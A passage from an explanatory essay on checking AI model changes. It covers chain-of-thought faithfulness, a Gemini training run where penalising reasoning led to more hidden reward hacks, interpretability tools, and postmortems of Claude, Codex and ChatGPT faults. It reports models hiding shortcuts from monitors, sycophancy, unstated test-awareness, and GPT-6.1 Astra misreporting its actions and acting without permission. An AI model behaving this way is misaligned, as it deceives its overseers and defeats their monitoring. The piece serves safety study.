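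The studies agree that models sometimes leave out what changed their answer, and that the omissions aren't random. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the results may overstate how complete the written reasoning is when a hint is right. Final answers are even less complete. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their answers to the user.

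*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider option B, find a good argument for it and answer B because of that argument. The written argument would then accurately describe the last stage of the reasoning, but not why the model reconsidered B. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, but text with such omissions still can't serve as intermediate code, which has to contain everything that affects the result.

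### The Gemini 4 Argon episode

A change in training can also alter how much the text leaves out. In October 2026, Google published an example along with its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and belonged to no production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself:

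| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A made-up scoring scheme shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gets 1 point if its solution passes the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning admits to a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6 on average. A shortcut always passes, so it scores 0 if the model admits to it and 1 if it doesn't. Training reinforces whatever scores best, so it favours shortcuts that the model doesn't mention.

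A developer who compared only the text before and after this run would have approved the change, because hacking-related terms had fallen by more than half, suggesting that the model had learned to cheat less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew in line with the features in the solutions, to 126. The model's text would have mentioned 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. Somebody who counted admissions would therefore see a fall even though hacking had increased. Checking the written steps in Lean wouldn't have helped, because the steps that mattered were missing.

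Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions, so its measure of hacking didn't depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. In a similar run after Google removed "thought visibility", mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the text caused the fall. But this is a single small run, and hacking in code is easier to recognise from the result than a biased recommendation is. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

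Other companies have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of current models, because evaluators may miss misbehaviour or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. If a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model may inherit the problem, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its hidden additions. However, OpenAI presented evidence that accidentally grading its models' reasoning had not made that reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis.

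Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the text informative, because a model that can work out more between one word and the next has to put less in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's design can have a similar effect. *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI is using "recurrent depth", a technique that can weaken the link between a model's text and its computation, although nobody had reported this as a problem in Astra.

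### Reading the internal activity instead

The numbers inside a model, called activations, determine its answer, so in that respect they resemble intermediate code more than the chain of thought does. But they lack a semantics in terms a person can use. The rules of arithmetic specify exactly how one layer's activations produce the next layer's, but not that a certain pattern means "the running total is 30" or "this is a test".

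Interpretability researchers propose meanings for a model's activations and can test them by intervening on those activations. Suppose a researcher proposes that, when a model works out (a + b) + c, a certain group of activations holds the sum a + b. To test this, the researcher runs the model on (2 + 3) + 4 and on (10 + 20) + 1, copies those activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 30 + 4 = 34. If it still answers 9, the model wasn't using those activations as proposed.

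This intervention comes close to testing a simulation relation, but it covers only the runs somebody tried and tests one proposed meaning at a time. The rest of the model may also affect the answer in ways the explanation doesn't mention. Compact proofs can bound the effect of what an explanation leaves out, but so far only in very small networks.

Newer tools produce explanations without a person guessing them first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt activation, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases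 in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this.

The method resembles the back-translation in *HERMES* and has a similar weakness. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "the sky is blue" stands for "the user is a doctor", and the rebuilt activations would still be accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. They found the descriptions informative anyway, and confirmed their case studies by other methods, such as changing the prompt. A developer who relied on a description without such confirmation would be trusting an unproved translation, as with Lean.

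Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which uses one fixed calculation per layer to read out concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Such a tool could show that a model represented a concept before a change but not after it. But it reads out single concepts and doesn't give the rules by which the model combines them, which a semantics would need.

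Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for something closer to a full semantics by breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

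Cammarata draws a different conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Early work found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they have too few neurons. Cammarata attributes the problem to ordinary flaws in the early networks and tools, and reports that with better designs 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer of such an image model are easy to interpret. He believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

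Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers would have something like a dictionary for a model's activations and could look for entries that changed during retraining. In a run like Google's, they might find activity that represents taking a shortcut even where the text no longer mentions one. They would have to keep these measurements out of the training reward, or the model could learn to take shortcuts without producing the activity researchers look for.

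## Failures seen in deployed AI systems

Companies that offer language models to the public keep changing the models and the software around them. Sometimes a change makes a model reason worse, and the company publishes an account of what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several such accounts since 2025. In most of these cases, the company started looking for the fault because users complained.

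### Three faults under unchanged weights

In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse although its weights had stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three overlapping faults:

| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Short prompts went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; main repair on 4 September |
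| Server setting | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| XLA compiler | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for the XLA fault.

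The XLA fault occurred in the step where the software picks the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random from the most probable ones, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software has to find these tokens across many chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. For example, a probability of 0.4005 becomes about 0.4004 at 16 bits. If that is the highest probability, and one operation finds the maximum at 32 bits while another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value reaches that maximum, the most probable token is dropped. Anthropic had seen the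 fault in the setting that always picks the most probable token, and added a workaround for that setting.

In late August 2025, Anthropic corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. The software used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of them. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results.

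The model's calculations can be right when this happens. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 96% after "The capital of France is" and the operation drops "Paris", the software has to pick one of the words that share the remaining 4%. The model then continues from the wrong word, which has become part of its reasoning.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and trials by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and may still give the right final answer. The scores were also noisy. If a fault spoiled 0.8% of answers, a model that normally scores 80% would score about 79.4%, but on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

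User reports were hard to interpret too. The three faults had different symptoms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The same prompt could succeed one time and fail the next. The XLA fault depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation, with little loss of speed. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

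A validator for the model's computation graph would probably have missed the XLA fault, because such validators usually treat an operation like top-k as a single trusted step. A differential test could have caught it by running the operation on a TPU and on an ordinary processor and comparing the results, but the test would have needed the same batch sizes and neighbouring operations as the real system. It could also have checked that the most probable token is always in the result, which should hold even for an approximate method. Anthropic's engineers eventually demonstrated the bug with a short program that gives correct results on ordinary processors.

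The routing fault was outside any compiled program, and every server may have done its calculations correctly. A check on each request could have caught the fault, because Anthropic knew which servers should handle which prompts.

### A search that found only small causes

OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week only proposing and testing possible causes, and found no single large fault.

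OpenAI found several small problems. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format, had made the model switch languages mid-answer. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse in evaluations, so OpenAI stopped using it.

The team also ran a differential test on the model's input, comparing the exact tokens sent to the model by versions of OpenAI's request-handling software from several different months. It found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools, which further analysis suggested were harmless. Inputs are much easier to compare than answers because even a small unexpected difference is worth investigating.

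Part of the decline came from a feature that worked as designed. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. A growing share of sessions used this feature, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary in a session. Average results could therefore worsen over time without any new fault. OpenAI changed the feature to avoid summarising earlier summaries and added a warning for users.

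### Less thinking and lost reasoning

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes to the program around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program seem frozen, and in internal tests medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

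No compiler method would have prevented this, because the tests had detected the loss in quality and Anthropic had accepted it. A compiler can optimize for speed freely because it has to keep the program's output the same. When a model thinks for less time, its answers change, so somebody has to decide how much quality to give up.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 and unintentionally shortened a third, called Extended. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that it restored Extended on 4 February. Comparing the old and new settings with the list of intended changes would have caught the mistake without running the model.

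The second change to Claude Code removed reasoning that the model needed. Claude's input normally includes its earlier reasoning on every turn, including its reasons for previous edits. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted older reasoning on every later turn too. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored input, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.

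The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April and later had two models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

A check on the requests sent to the model could have caught this bug. If Claude produces three pieces of reasoning, R1, R2 and R3, after the user returns, the next request should contain all three, but the faulty program would send only R3. Like Liu and colleagues' checker for translated requests, this check wouldn't require judging the model's answers. The test would have to include an hour's pause followed by several turns, which ordinary tests may leave out.

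The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see the effect of each, and used a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Differential testing found this fault only after the team had added tasks that exposed it.

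Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised to test every change to the instructions on each model separately, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

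### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

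The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a system's reward can each pass a separate test but together favor flattery over honesty, as made-up scores illustrate. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on a measure of how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If either change alone makes users' liking count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If both changes are made, liking counts for 40% and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

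OpenAI's evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. The users' approval was poor evidence that the model was not sycophantic, because people often like being flattered.

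By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that concerns about deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if they rested only on testers' judgement and the metrics looked good.

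Validating the compiled graph would not have caught the sycophancy, because every calculation could be right. A differential test would have shown many changed answers, but OpenAI wanted most of those changes. The company's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it, so the process had no oracle for that property.

### A habit nobody had thought to rule out

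OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, a habit that no rule covered. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed these words asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits.

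The habit was most common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI found that the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. The company also used some of the models' answers as training examples, which could reinforce the habit. As with Thompson's compiler, the fault could remain after its source was removed, though this fault was unintended. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still had the habit.

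The harm was slight, but a reward could spread a more serious tendency in the same way. Nobody would think to include a rule against mentioning goblins more often than before in a specification. A broad differential test could still have detected the increase by comparing how often each word appears in two models' answers, without a list of suspicious words. A person would then have to decide whether the increase mattered.

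Release checks did stop a later OpenAI model. On 28 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was less prone to laziness but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. In 2025, OpenAI used its deception evaluations mainly to track progress, not to block releases. The Astra decision is consistent with its promise to change this, though the reports don't establish that the new policy caused it.

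### What the companies' accounts leave out

These cases don't show how often changes go wrong. Companies choose what to publish and rarely describe a change that did no harm, so outsiders don't know how many changes the same checks handled correctly. The two extra newlines in Codex's input became public only because OpenAI was already investigating complaints.

The cases also over-represent faults that users can see. Users can easily spot a Thai word in an English answer, but would struggle to notice a slightly worse assessment of a legal contract or the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's Gemini training run. Some complaints may also describe faults that don't exist. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that reports of declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

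First notices can understate a problem. Willison quotes one from Anthropic that reported 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1. The full account, published in September, covered three faults over more than a month. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on its status page for these faults, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September, minutes before announcing that it had identified the causes. OpenAI's notice about retiring the Nerdy personality mentioned simpler options and better responses but did not mention goblins.

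*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside user, johnzfitch, describes a fault that OpenAI introduced on 1 October 2025 in a security measure that ran before the main Codex program started. The fault affected the environment of the agent's tools, not the model itself. OpenAI's October investigation was thorough but did not report it. The user says that on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the faulty version came out, they sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect.
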